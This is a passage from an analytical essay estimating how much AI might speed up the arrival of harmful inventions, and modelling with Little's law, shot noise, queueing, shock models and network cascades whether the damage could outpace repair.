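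This tenfold speed-up applies to AI, not to drugs, drones or pesticides. Chan and colleagues say that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general by much, because people would still need time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialized materials and comply with regulations. They also think AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

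The same authors worry that an intelligence explosion would leave less time to adapt, especially where a threat needs less physical work than its remedy. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. Physical bottlenecks might therefore slow the remedy more than the harm. In software, they think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, although slow decisions inside organizations might still delay defenders.

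### What AI has discovered so far

The best evidence that AI can produce new ideas quickly comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented an AI-generated solution to a problem about fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. It included a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. According to The Week's *Proof*, 10,000 AI agents produced the answer in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that was 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full-time.

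Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, said that the proof drew on unpublished work they had done with an OpenAI model. OpenAI denies this. The dispute matters more for credit than for the arrival rate. If the two were, say, a year from a solution, AI brought the result forward by a year, whoever had the main idea. That would still be a much smaller speed-up than from 90 years to four days.

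People also need time to check such results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen and his colleagues found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution. In October OpenAI announced another result, on the mathematical foundations of a theory that physicists use to describe subatomic particles. A committee of five physicists accepted it in November after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Scientists need this understanding to build on a result, but somebody who wants to misuse an invention may only need it to work.

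Turning an answer into a technology also takes much more work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicist Edward Witten considers the result a very important milestone but thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. None of these proofs is a gray ball or obviously close to becoming one.

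Results in biology are closer to the question, but more modest. In September 2026 Anthropic said its AI agents had found a new system of enzymes in the genes of viruses, which it suspected might be useful for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge database of DNA for 21 hours, and Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. But the company does not yet have a method for editing genes, because it has not worked out what the enzymes do. That will take laboratory experiments, which the agents could not do.

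Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Anthropic's AI while using it. Anthropic replied in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train the AI on users' conversations and knew of no earlier published work on the system. So this case doesn't show how much faster AI would find something that no human group was close to finding.

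### Turning a design into something that works

A good test of how much AI helps with physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone tried a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. (The tasks used a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.)

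The main result was that AI made no detectable difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, although this difference could be due to chance. They also got further into the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

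So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect of those models on beginners, but weak evidence against a doubling. Newer models might help more, but a real beginner would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied.

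The trial also shows why tests on a computer are a poor guide to this step. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. Experts surveyed before the trial expected 27 per cent of the people with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times as many as did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The gap between this result and the laboratory trial's suggests that a lack of hands-on skill held people back.

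Skilled researchers make most new inventions, so they may be more important to watch than beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some biological design work on their own and let experts try out far more designs than before, while humans still do the laboratory work. An expert with strong laboratory skills but too few ideas would gain more than a beginner who lacks both. The number of designs a laboratory can test still limits this gain, unless AI is good enough at picking the few worth testing.

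A working program is ready to use, and writing it requires no laboratory. Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. This measure isn't specific to hacking, but attackers need many of the same skills. AI agents have already broken into a real company's systems during a test. If AI speeds up the arrival of gray balls soon, they will probably be new kinds of cyberattack and online fraud.

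### Discovery is not deployment

The main objection is that discovering something is only a small part of putting it to use. Central power stations started selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920, partly because owners had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit. Firms that want to use AI face similar problems because they have to reorganize work, check the results and answer for mistakes. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems that do well on tests sometimes fail to make people more productive. If firms take years to adopt AI, and more years to adopt what it invents, even a rapid increase in discoveries might come into use gradually.

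The usual reply is that a harmful use needs few adopters. A better accounting system does little for the economy until thousands of firms have installed it, but a single gang with better fraud software can attack millions of people. The gang doesn't need to satisfy a regulator or retrain a workforce. Sellers of illegal drugs don't ask for approval either, while regulation can delay honest inventors for a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on approving a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

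An invention like this can be dangerous even if it is hard to use. If one person in a million wanted to misuse it and only one in 20 of them could get it to work, there would still be 400 misusers worldwide. The police could manage the new crime if each misuser stole from a few hundred people, but the invention would be among the worst gray balls if each could shut down a city's water supply.

But the reply applies only to some gray balls. Cigarettes, leaded petrol and addictive apps did most of their damage because huge numbers of people used them, and slower adoption would have reduced it. Such inventions usually come from firms, so the delays that slow useful inventions slow these too, and may give governments time to act before many people are exposed. Fraud, cyberattacks, illegal drugs and some weapons can do harm with few adopters. The objection from slow deployment is weak for these,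 at least when the method is software or a recipe, but weapons that need a factory would still take time to deploy.

AI can also increase harm without any new invention. Someone who couldn't write convincing letters in a foreign language can now use AI to run an old scam in ten countries, which raises the number of incidents. It may matter little to the agencies that have to respond whether the added incidents come from new inventions or old methods.

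### How many inventions are harmful?

How often gray balls arrive depends on both the speed of invention and the share of inventions that are harmful. MacAskill and Moorhouse give examples of dangerous technologies but don't estimate that share, and neither do Chan and colleagues or Bostrom.

Any estimate of the share of inventions that are harmful would depend heavily on how harm is defined. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the past century with a list of about 28 technologies. Three are plainly weapons: assault rifles, the atomic bomb, and biological and chemical weapons. Also counting drones, social media, fracking, offshore drilling and synthetic fertilizers, which have both benefits and harms, would bring the total to eight. The share would therefore range from about a tenth to nearly a third. MacAskill and Moorhouse chose the list to show how much had changed, so it gives no information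 about the many minor inventions that have been forgotten.

There is also no good reason to assume AI raises or lowers the share of inventions that are harmful. Criminals will use it to look for harmful inventions, while companies and universities, which have much more money, will mostly look for useful ones. If the share stays the same, harmful invention speeds up exactly as much as invention in general.

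### The range of arrival rates

On this assumption, we can compare a few cases. Each figure is the average rate at which inventions come into use over a decade, as a multiple of the present rate.

| Case | Multiple of today's arrival rate |
|---|---|
| Laboratories, factories and regulators limit the number of inventions, and AI only adds ideas | About 1 |
| Software inventions arrive ten times as fast, and everything else stays the same | About 3, if a fifth of harmful inventions are software |
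| AI matches human researchers, but extra thinking quickly loses value | Up to 7 |
| A century of progress in a decade | 10 |
| The conservative scenario of MacAskill and Moorhouse, with no physical limits | About 30 |

The last three rows require AI to match all human researchers first. Until then, the most likely outcome seems to be between no change and a threefold rise, with any increase mostly in fraud and cyberattacks. The fifth used to calculate the threefold figure is only a guess. A tenfold rise in the years after AI matches human researchers is possible, but only if laboratories and factories grow very quickly or matter much less than they do now. A thirtyfold rise in physical inventions is hard to believe.

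Nobody knows the starting rate well either. A tenfold speed-up would bring one serious gray ball into use each year if the current rate is one every ten years, but ten each year if the current rate is already one a year.

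## When does damage pile up faster than it is repaired?

Even a tenfold rise in harmful inventions would do little lasting harm if people repaired the damage ten times as fast. Three small models compare the speed of harm with the speed of repair. The first counts hazards that nobody has yet brought under control, the second tracks damage as it builds up and fades, and the third describes an office that deals with incidents one at a time. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real world, but the models show which quantities matter most and how sharply the results can change when one of them changes.

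### Counting open hazards

Call a harmful invention open during its time to control. If $\lambda$ new hazards arrive each year and each takes $W$ years to control on average, then the average number open at once is

$$L=\lambda W.$$

This is Little's law, named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) explains that it holds because a customer standing in a queue adds one to its length and, at the same moment, adds to his own waiting time. Similarly, a hazard that stays open for five years adds five hazard-years to the total. Dividing this total by the length of the period gives the average number of hazards open.

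If one new hazard appears each year and each takes 15 years to control, about 15 are uncontrolled at any time. If 100 appear in a decade and control still takes 15 years, all 100 are uncontrolled at the end of the decade, along with five from before it began. Control would have to take 1.5 years to keep the number at about 15.

The number of open hazards has not reached a steady state by the end of the decade. If hazards kept arriving at ten a year, it would level off at 150 after 15 years. Little also proved a version of the law that is exact for any finite period, provided we count only the waiting time that falls within that period. The hundred hazards are open for an average of five years each during the decade, so the average number open is 10 per year × 5 years = 50, as the count climbs from zero to 100.

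The law needs very few assumptions, so hazards can arrive in bursts and agencies can deal with them in any order. It also applies to each kind of hazard separately, and the results can be added to get the total number of open hazards. For example, suppose a new physical hazard appears every five years and takes 20 years to control, while four software hazards appear every year and take one year each. Each kind then accounts for four open hazards on average. If AI multiplied only the software hazards by ten, the total would rise from 8 to 44, and defenders would have to control each software hazard in about five weeks to bring the total back to 8.

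The arrival rate is easy to get wrong. In *Little's Law and Related Results*, Wolff (2011) describes designing his wine cellar. He expected to drink 200 bottles a year and keep each for five years, so he built a little more than 1,000 spaces, but the cellar was too small because he had underestimated how many bottles would pass through it. An agency that bases its budget on the last decade's hazards could likewise underestimate how many new ones will arrive.

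Little's law only gives the number of open hazards, though, so a minor fraud counts as much as a new weapon. It also takes the time to control a hazard as given, but a government with 100 open hazards would probably take longer to control each one than a government with 15.

### Damage that fades

The second model measures damage instead of counting hazards. Each incident knocks out some of a society's capacity at once, and people then repair a constant fraction of the remaining damage per unit of time. Mathematicians call this a shot noise process, after the electrical noise in vacuum tubes that it originally described. Tamborrino and Lansky (2020), in *Shot noise, weak convergence and diffusion approximations*, use it for the voltage of a nerve cell, and others have applied it to rainfall, earthquakes and insurance. If incidents arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, each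 does damage $D$, and the recovery rate is $r$, the long-run shortfall in capacity has

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\lambda D}{r},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\lambda D^2}{2r}.$$

Suppose a healthy society has a capacity of 100, each incident removes 4, and the recovery rate is 0.5 a year, so people repair half of any damage in about 17 months. With one incident a year, the average shortfall is 1 × 4 / 0.5, or 8. With ten a year, it is 80, which leaves a fifth of normal capacity. With ten a year and recovery three times as fast, it is about 27.

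The formula for the mean follows the same logic as Little's law. Wolff presents an extension of the law in which each arrival contributes an amount that can vary over time, instead of only being counted as present or absent. Here each incident causes a loss of 4 units that lasts two years on average, or 8 unit-years, so one incident a year keeps the average shortfall at 8 units.

The shortfall varies around its average. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing, is 4 with one incident a year, about 13 with ten, and about 7 with ten and faster recovery. With a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 13, the shortfall would exceed 100 about 6 per cent of the time. A society can't lose more capacity than it has, so the model no longer holds at that point, but such a society would clearly be in desperate trouble.

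The shortfall would take some years to reach 80. If incidents went from one a year to ten overnight, the average shortfall would rise from 8 to 36 after one year, 54 after two and 74 after five. If the rush then ended, the shortfall would fall back to about 13 within another five years. In this model every society recovers, however badly damaged, because the recovery rate never changes. If repair slows as capacity falls, which is quite likely, the model is too optimistic.

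### How long until a bad enough year?

The risk of collapse depends on how long it takes for damage to first pass some dangerous level. *Exact mean first-passage time and a Poisson-smoothing crossover in renewal shot noise* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an exact formula for this waiting time. The blows in its model vary randomly in size, with many small ones and a few much larger than average. A society can pass the dangerous level because of one huge blow or several moderate ones close together.

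In the earlier invented example, a society is in danger once its capacity falls below 40, a shortfall of more than 60. If people never repaired anything, blows averaging 4 units would push the shortfall past 60 after 16 incidents on average. If they repaired everything instantly, only a single blow larger than 60 would be enough, which would take about 3.3 million incidents. With a recovery rate of 0.5 and one incident a year, Wang and Zhang's formula gives a wait of about 34,000 years. Overlapping damage therefore brings the danger about a hundred times sooner than single large blows would, even in a fairly calm world.

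| Incidents a year | Average damage from each | Recovery rate per year | Average shortfall | Average time until the shortfall first passes 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 34,000 years |
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 80 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 27 | 25 years |
| 1 | 40 | 1.5 | 27 | 3.5 years |

Faster recovery helps a great deal in the third row, but that society is still far worse off than the one in the first row. Its average shortfall is only a little more than three times as large, but it reaches the danger level in less than a thousandth of the time. A government that tracked only the average might think it had nearly solved the problem.

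The last two rows have the same average shortfall, but one incident a year that does 40 units of damage is much more dangerous than ten that do 4 each, because the variance depends on the square of the damage. So a few gray balls close in severity to the atomic bomb could matter more than many minor ones that do the same total damage.

The 34,000 years should not reassure anyone much, because the figure assumes that very large incidents are extremely rare and that incidents arrive independently. Very large incidents could be more common in the real world. Wang and Zhang stress that the spacing of incidents can matter as well as their average rate. If each incident does exactly 4 units of damage, the shortfall peaks at about 10 with one incident every year, and at about 40 with ten in the same week once a decade. The average shortfall is 8 in both cases. Bostrom's elastic bands between balls,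 where one discovery pulls several others out of the urn, would produce such bunches.

### An office with a fixed staff

The third model looks at the people doing the repair. Suppose that an office can close $\mu$ cases a year, that $\lambda$ arrive, and that both the gaps between arrivals and the work per case vary at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival until the office closes it is

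$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}.$$

An office that can close 100 cases a year and receives 50 keeps each case open for about a week on average. If it receives 95, each stays open for about ten weeks. The number of cases has not quite doubled, but each stays open about ten times as long, so by Little's law the average number open rises from 1 to 19. At 99 cases a year, each stays open for a full year. These delays occur because cases arrive unevenly, and a busy office has little slack for catching up, so it is often still working through one bunch when the next arrives.

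Above 100 per cent load, the backlog grows without limit. If cases rise from 50 to 150 a year at an office that can handle about 100, the backlog grows by about 50 a year. After five years, about 250 cases would be waiting, and a new one would wait two and a half years for its turn. If arrivals then fell back to 50, the office would need another five years to clear the backlog. A short burst of harmful inventions could thus keep an agency behind for twice as long as the burst lasted. Some real agencies have run up backlogs when new hazards outpaced them.

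One slow case can also delay all the others. Wolff gives the average wait before work starts as $\lambda E(S^2)/2(1-\rho)$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which cases arrive, $\rho$ is the load and $E(S^2)$ is the average of the squared working time per case. If every case in the earlier example of an office with 50 cases a year needs just under four days of work, a new case waits less than two days on average. If instead 99 cases in every 100 need under two days each and the hundredth needs six months, the average wait rises to about 46 days, even though the total work is the same and the office is still idle half the time.

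A new kind of hazard is likely to be the six-month case, because nobody has a method for dealing with it yet. The office could do the easy cases first, which usually shortens the average wait, as Wolff notes. But the new hazards, where a quick answer would prevent the most harm, would then wait longest.

The queue also gives some reason for optimism, because the time per case depends on the gap between $\mu$ and $\lambda$. An office that received 150 cases a year could return to one week per case by raising its capacity from 100 to 200. Doubling capacity would therefore be enough for three times the cases, provided that the extra resources made work on each case faster. Hiring might not do this at first, because experienced staff would have to train the newcomers, but software that did the routine parts of an investigation might.

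An overloaded office would probably drop minor cases or spend less time on each case rather than let its queue grow forever. The recorded backlog would then be smaller, but fraudsters whose cases the office had dropped would carry on stealing.

The queue and the shot noise model give different results under extreme pressure because they make different assumptions about repair. In the shot noise model, a society with a shortfall of 80 repairs 40 units of damage a year, ten times as much as one with a shortfall of 8. In the queue, the office can never close more than 100 cases a year, however many are waiting. Suppose the society could repair at most 10 units a year. It could easily keep up with one incident a year that did 4 units of damage. Ten such incidents would do 40 units a year, so the shortfall would grow by 30 a year and use up the society's capacity in a little over three years,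 instead of settling at 80.

Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of damage. Countries move builders and money to a city after an earthquake, so repair grows with damage up to a point. Investigators, toxicologists and judges take years to train, so the queue seems the better model for harms that need them. I expect those harms to include most gray balls that do their damage through crime or poisoning.

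### Shocks and wear in machines

Engineers have used models like these for decades to predict when machines will fail. In *Shock Models and Wear Processes*, Esary, Marshall and Proschan (1973) considered a device that suffers shocks at random times and breaks once the accumulated damage passes a threshold. They showed that if each shock is more likely than the last to break the device, its risk of failure per year rises with age, even if shocks become no more frequent. Likewise, a society that never repaired anything would face a growing risk of collapse even if moderately harmful technologies arrived at a constant rate.

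*On a terminating shock process with independent wear increments* (Cha and Finkelstein, 2009) combines this kind of model with an "extreme" one, in which only the size of the current shock matters. In *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014), each shock either destroys the system at once, with some probability, or adds to its wear. This is close to drawing from an urn that holds both black and gray balls. Suppose that one invention in a thousand is black and that each of the others does 4 units of damage. If nobody repairs anything, the sixteenth invention takes the shortfall past 60, and the chance of drawing a black ball by then is under 2 per cent. If repair keeps up, the gray balls never bring the society down, and the first black ball comes after a thousand inventions on average. How dangerous accumulation is relative to a single disaster therefore depends heavily on repair.

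In delta-shock models, failure depends only on the timing of shocks, not on how much damage each one does. *Generalized Shock Model Based On The Frequency of Shocks* (Arunachalam, 2016) explains that the system fails when two successive shocks come closer together than a time $\delta$, the time the system needs to recover. If $\delta$ is one month and shocks arrive at random once a year on average, two come within a month of each other about once every 12 or 13 years. At ten shocks a year, this happens nearly six times a year. The number of close pairs can therefore grow much faster than the number of shocks, in this case about 70-fold for a tenfold increase.

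In Arunachalam's own version, the system survives some close pairs of shocks and fails only at the $k$th. If a government could cope with two double emergencies but not a third, it would last about 39 years on average at one shock a year, and under eight months at ten a year. Real governments don't fail after a fixed number of double emergencies, and an agency might well learn from its first how to handle the next.

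Other engineering models add features to the three simple ones. In *An optimal replacement policy under variable shocks and self-healing patterns* (2024), the system heals between shocks but tolerates less damage as it ages. In *Condition-based maintenance for a system subject to multiple degradation processes* (2024), each shock temporarily raises the rate at which new deterioration processes begin. If a shock initially raises that rate by one process a year, and the increase shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each year, the shock eventually causes one extra process on average. A criminal gang that used the profits from one scam to develop the next would have a comparable effect.

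The simple models add up the damage from each disruption, so they also leave out the interactions between disruptions on which Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends. This probably makes them underestimate the cumulative damage. They treat all capacity as a single pool, which probably makes them overestimate it, because hazards that need different specialists can overlap without much trouble. For example, a wave of fraud and a poisoned water supply would occupy different agencies for much of the time.

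Damage thresholds are harder to estimate for societies than for machines. Engineers can test thousands of identical pumps to find out how much damage a pump can take, but there is only one world civilization, and nobody knows its threshold, how quickly it recovers, or even whether a threshold exists.

### Why the speed of invention matters

Some damage is permanent, and the speed of invention does not change its final total. If 20 inventions each do 4 units of permanent damage to a society, the total is 80 whether they arrive over 20 years or two. If people can repair the damage at a continuous rate of 50% of what remains per year, the average damage left at the end is about 8 units in the slow case and 51 in the fast one. Faster invention makes things worse in this example only because it leaves less time for repair.

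In the shot noise model, each incident causes a loss of 8 unit-years even with repair, however fast invention proceeds. Faster invention makes the shortfall deeper and shorter but leaves the total loss the same. A deep, short shortfall is worse than a shallow, long one only if the depth itself causes harm, for instance by bringing a society closer to its recovery threshold or by slowing repair.

Speed can also matter because people learn from earlier incidents, and this applies even when the damage is permanent. Suppose that, two years after the first incident, people develop a defence that halves the damage from all later ones. If the 20 incidents come once a year, the first two do 4 units of damage each and the other 18 do 2 each, for a total of 44. If all 20 come within the first two years, before the defence exists, the total is 80.

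*Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, describes a similar condition for existential risk. It considers risky experiments that a society would carry out sooner or later. Carrying them out earlier does not by itself change the cumulative risk. But faster growth raises the total if each additional experiment in a year adds more risk than the one before (that is, if the risk per year is strictly convex in the rate of experiments). For instance, if the yearly risk equals the square of the number of experiments, one experiment a year for ten years adds ten units of risk, and ten in a single year add a hundred. Overlap and queues near full load are plausible reasons why gray balls might behave like this.

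Faster progress may also reduce risk. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time spent in a dangerous condition, from step or transition risks, which come from moving to a new condition. The EA Forum's entry on the distinction gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since a collision is more likely over a longer period. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying advanced AI would leave more time for state risks to accumulate.

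An open hazard is a state risk, because it can do harm in every year until somebody controls it. A hundred hazards that each take 15 years to control expose people to 1,500 hazard-years. If each took 1.5 years, the exposure would be 150 hazard-years, even if all hundred arrived in a single decade. With one new hazard a year, 15 would normally be open at once. If invention and control both sped up tenfold, that number would stay the same, but the world would go through all hundred in a tenth of the time.

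In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology across all sectors tends to lower the chance that a man-made existential catastrophe ever happens, because society spends less time at each level of technology and becomes richer sooner, which makes it willing to give up more for safety. They expect risk to rise at first and then fall as people grow rich enough to pay for protection. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

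Their 2024 argument assumes that the speed-up reaches every sector equally. This is the assumption most in doubt for gray balls. If AI let criminals write new fraud software ten times as fast while courts, regulators and police worked at their old pace, hazards would arrive ten times as fast and each would take at least as long to control as before. The number of uncontrolled hazards would then rise at least tenfold, and people would be no richer or safer.

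## How could earlier damage make a later shock unrecoverable?

In the simple models, a society always repairs its damage if it gets enough time. Suppose instead that a healthy society has 100 units of capacity and that any society falling below 40 keeps declining, as in an earlier example. Two societies then suffer the same shock, which removes 40 units from each. The first has one moderate incident a year, and the average shortfall of 8 calculated earlier puts it at 92 before the shock. It falls to 52 and recovers. The second has ten times as many incidents, and although it repairs damage three times as fast, its average shortfall is 27. It falls from 73 to 33 and keeps declining.

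Neither the erosion nor the shock alone would have ruined the second society. But the result depends on the threshold of 40, which is an invented number. Both societies would have recovered with a threshold of 30, and neither would have with a threshold of 55.

A threshold could also slow down the societies that stay above it. One simple way to write this is

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\frac{(C-T)(100-C)}{120},$$

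where $C$ is capacity and $T$ is the threshold, here 40. Near full capacity, people repair damage at a rate of 0.5 a year, as in the earlier examples. The rate shrinks to zero as capacity falls towards 40, and below 40 capacity declines by itself. The first society now needs about six and a half years to climb from 52 back to 92, compared with about three and a half if repair had kept its normal speed. For the first four of those years it is below 80, so a second shock of 40 would finish it.

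### What could create a threshold

A state would have a threshold if, past some point, each loss of capacity caused further losses faster than people could repair them. For example, suppose a hospital with 100 nursing posts can train 12 new nurses a year. Eight nurses leave in a normal year, and overwork drives out two more for every ten empty posts. With 10 vacancies, 10 nurses leave and the hospital can recover. With 20 vacancies, 12 leave and staffing stays the same. With 30, 14 leave, and the number of nurses falls a little faster every year.

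Trust could work in a similar way. Many people pay their taxes willingly as long as they believe others do, so visible evasion may encourage more evasion and leave less money for inspectors. People who stop trusting a health ministry may ignore its next warning, and the resulting deaths could reduce their trust further. Postponed maintenance is harder to see. A water company that delays replacing old pipes spends more on emergency repairs, which leaves less money for replacing pipes the next year.

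Government debt is an example of how suddenly a threshold can move. To keep its debt steady as a share of GDP, a government needs a budget surplus, before interest, equal to its debt multiplied by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. Suppose it owes 120 per cent of GDP and can manage a surplus of at most 4 per cent. If the gap is two percentage points, it needs a surplus of 2.4 per cent, which it can manage. If a shock frightens lenders and the gap rises to five points, it needs 6 per cent, which it can't. Its debt then grows as a share of GDP, and lenders become more frightened.

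Each of these spirals could be stopped. The hospital could close wards or raise pay, and the government could default, or borrow from its central bank or its allies. States have defaulted many times and carried on. But these remedies usually require some money, authority or goodwill, and a series of gray balls might use up several of these reserves at once. That risk is a better reason than any single spiral to worry that a whole state has a threshold, since a threshold for one hospital or agency doesn't imply one for the state.

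A government's decline could also stop short of collapse. A government that had lost most of its capacity might give up most of its tasks and do the remaining ones adequately. It would be stuck at that low level, perhaps until outsiders helped.

### How harms make one another worse

Separate harms can worsen each other because the same people have to respond to them. A wave of fraud or a new kind of ransomware may be manageable by itself, but both need investigators who understand computers. Delays rise steeply as an office approaches full load, so each problem lasts longer than it would have alone, and criminals do more damage.

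One failure can also cause another directly. If thieves copy a hospital's records, other criminals can use the personal details to impersonate patients to their banks. Even without a failure, one invention can make another more harmful. A new synthetic drug would reach more people if dealers had cheap delivery drones and untraceable payments.

The most worrying interactions are feedbacks, in which two problems keep worsening each other. In Kasirzadeh's political example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Well-meant reactions can also create feedbacks. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that when food prices jump, governments often restrict trade to protect their own supplies, which usually pushes prices up further.

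Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest using the polycrisis framework to trace such links. It distinguishes slow stresses that weaken a system, fast triggers that push it out of balance, and the crisis that follows. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, years of lending against overvalued houses were a stress, and the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers was a trigger. In a polycrisis, several systems share a stress or a trigger, or a crisis in one system adds to the stresses on another. Most gray balls would be stresses. A long wave of fraud might make people distrust online banking, for instance, and a rumour about one bank could then start a run on several.

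The framework helps investigators list the links to check, but it gives no way of measuring how strong they are, and someone determined to find a link between two crises can usually draw one. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that damage can grow well beyond the original hazard without any tipping point. Harms could therefore compound badly in a society that would still recover every time, so evidence that they compound is not evidence of a threshold.

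Compounding could nevertheless make a rush of inventions much worse than the simple sums suggest. Going from 15 open hazards to 100 raises the number of possible pairs from 105 to 4,950, so if a fixed share of pairs interact, the number of interactions rises about 47-fold. If each new hazard interacts with only two or three others, however many there are, interactions grow no faster than hazards. The second case seems more realistic for hazards as different as a pesticide and a telephone scam. Different kinds of cyberattack and online fraud may be closer to the first, because they use the same stolen data and strain the same defenders.

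### When one network depends on another

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives an exact solution for one kind of compounding. It models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station's electricity. To work, a station or computer must also stay connected to the main body of its own network.

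Suppose some power stations fail at random. The computers they supply lose power, which breaks the computer network into pieces. Computers cut off in the small pieces stop working, and so do the power stations that rely on them. This breaks up the power grid further, and the damage passes back and forth until the failures stop or both networks collapse.

If the links within each network are random and each node has $k$ of them on average, the pair collapses once the share of nodes that survive the initial failure drops below about $2.45/k$. The threshold for a single network is $1/k$. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent.

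The share of nodes still working once the failures stop, $P$, satisfies

$$P=p\,(1-e^{-kP})^2,$$

where $p$ is the share that survived the initial failure. With four links per node, an initial loss of 30 per cent leaves 56 per cent of the nodes working, and a loss of 38 per cent leaves 37 per cent. A loss of 39 per cent leaves practically none. A single network would instead shrink smoothly to nothing.

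A healthy pair of networks that lost 9 per cent of its nodes would keep about 85 per cent working. If nobody had repaired an earlier loss of 30 per cent, losing the same 9 per cent would bring down both networks. Just past the threshold for collapse, the failures slow down for many rounds before they speed up again, so engineers could easily think that the worst was over.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other. For example, a country's main payments centre might get its electricity from a minor substation.

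However, the model leaves out most of what protects real systems, such as repairs during the cascade and backup generators in hospitals. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper, also considers networks that depend on each other only partly, and weaker dependence can make the loss gradual instead of sudden. Later work listed in the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) proposes reinforcing some nodes to prevent the collapse altogether. Engineers usually restore a power grid within days of a blackout, so a network's collapse is not necessarily unrecoverable for society.

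### Persuasion, a cyberattack and an outbreak

Here is an invented example with three kinds of harm. Without any countermeasures, each case of a disease would infect three other people. Vaccination protects 60 per cent of the population, and testing and isolation prevent 40 per cent of the remaining infections. Each case then infects 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72 others, so outbreaks die out.

Now suppose somebody uses AI to send millions of people personal messages against the vaccine, and coverage falls to 50 per cent. Separately, criminals use AI to write software that disables laboratory computers, which makes testing and isolation less effective.

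| Situation | People protected by vaccination | Remaining infections prevented by testing and isolation | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 40% | 0.72 |
| After the propaganda | 50% | 40% | 0.90 |
| After the cyberattack | 60% | 25% | 0.90 |
| After both | 50% | 25% | 1.13 |

The disease still dies out after either attack alone, but it spreads after both. Starting from 100 cases, 20 rounds of infection later there are about 12 new cases per round after one attack and more than 1,000 after both. The propaganda could have come two years before the other attack, and officials might have dismissed it as a minor problem because no outbreak followed.

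The threshold of one new infection per case is well established, unlike the recovery threshold for a society. The effects of the two attacks are guesses, though, and ten points would be a large fall in vaccination for propaganda alone to cause. The outbreak would also be far from a collapse. People avoid crowds when they see others dying, and technicians can restore the computers. Repairing either kind of damage brings the figure back to 0.90. Because the harms multiply, they are worse together, but each repair is also more valuable. In Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, which has similar elements, nearly all the repairs fail.

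The outbreak could also delay repairs if the disease struck the technicians who were restoring the computers, or if hospitals full of patients had no time to install new software. Either delay would lengthen the outbreak. The damage would become very hard to undo only if the outbreak kept people from restoring the computers and the lack of computers kept the outbreak going.

### Harms that don't compound

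Many harms are independent. A polluting new fertilizer and an investment scam have different victims, and different agencies deal with them. If a country has enough specialists of each kind, ten such problems do about ten times the damage of one.

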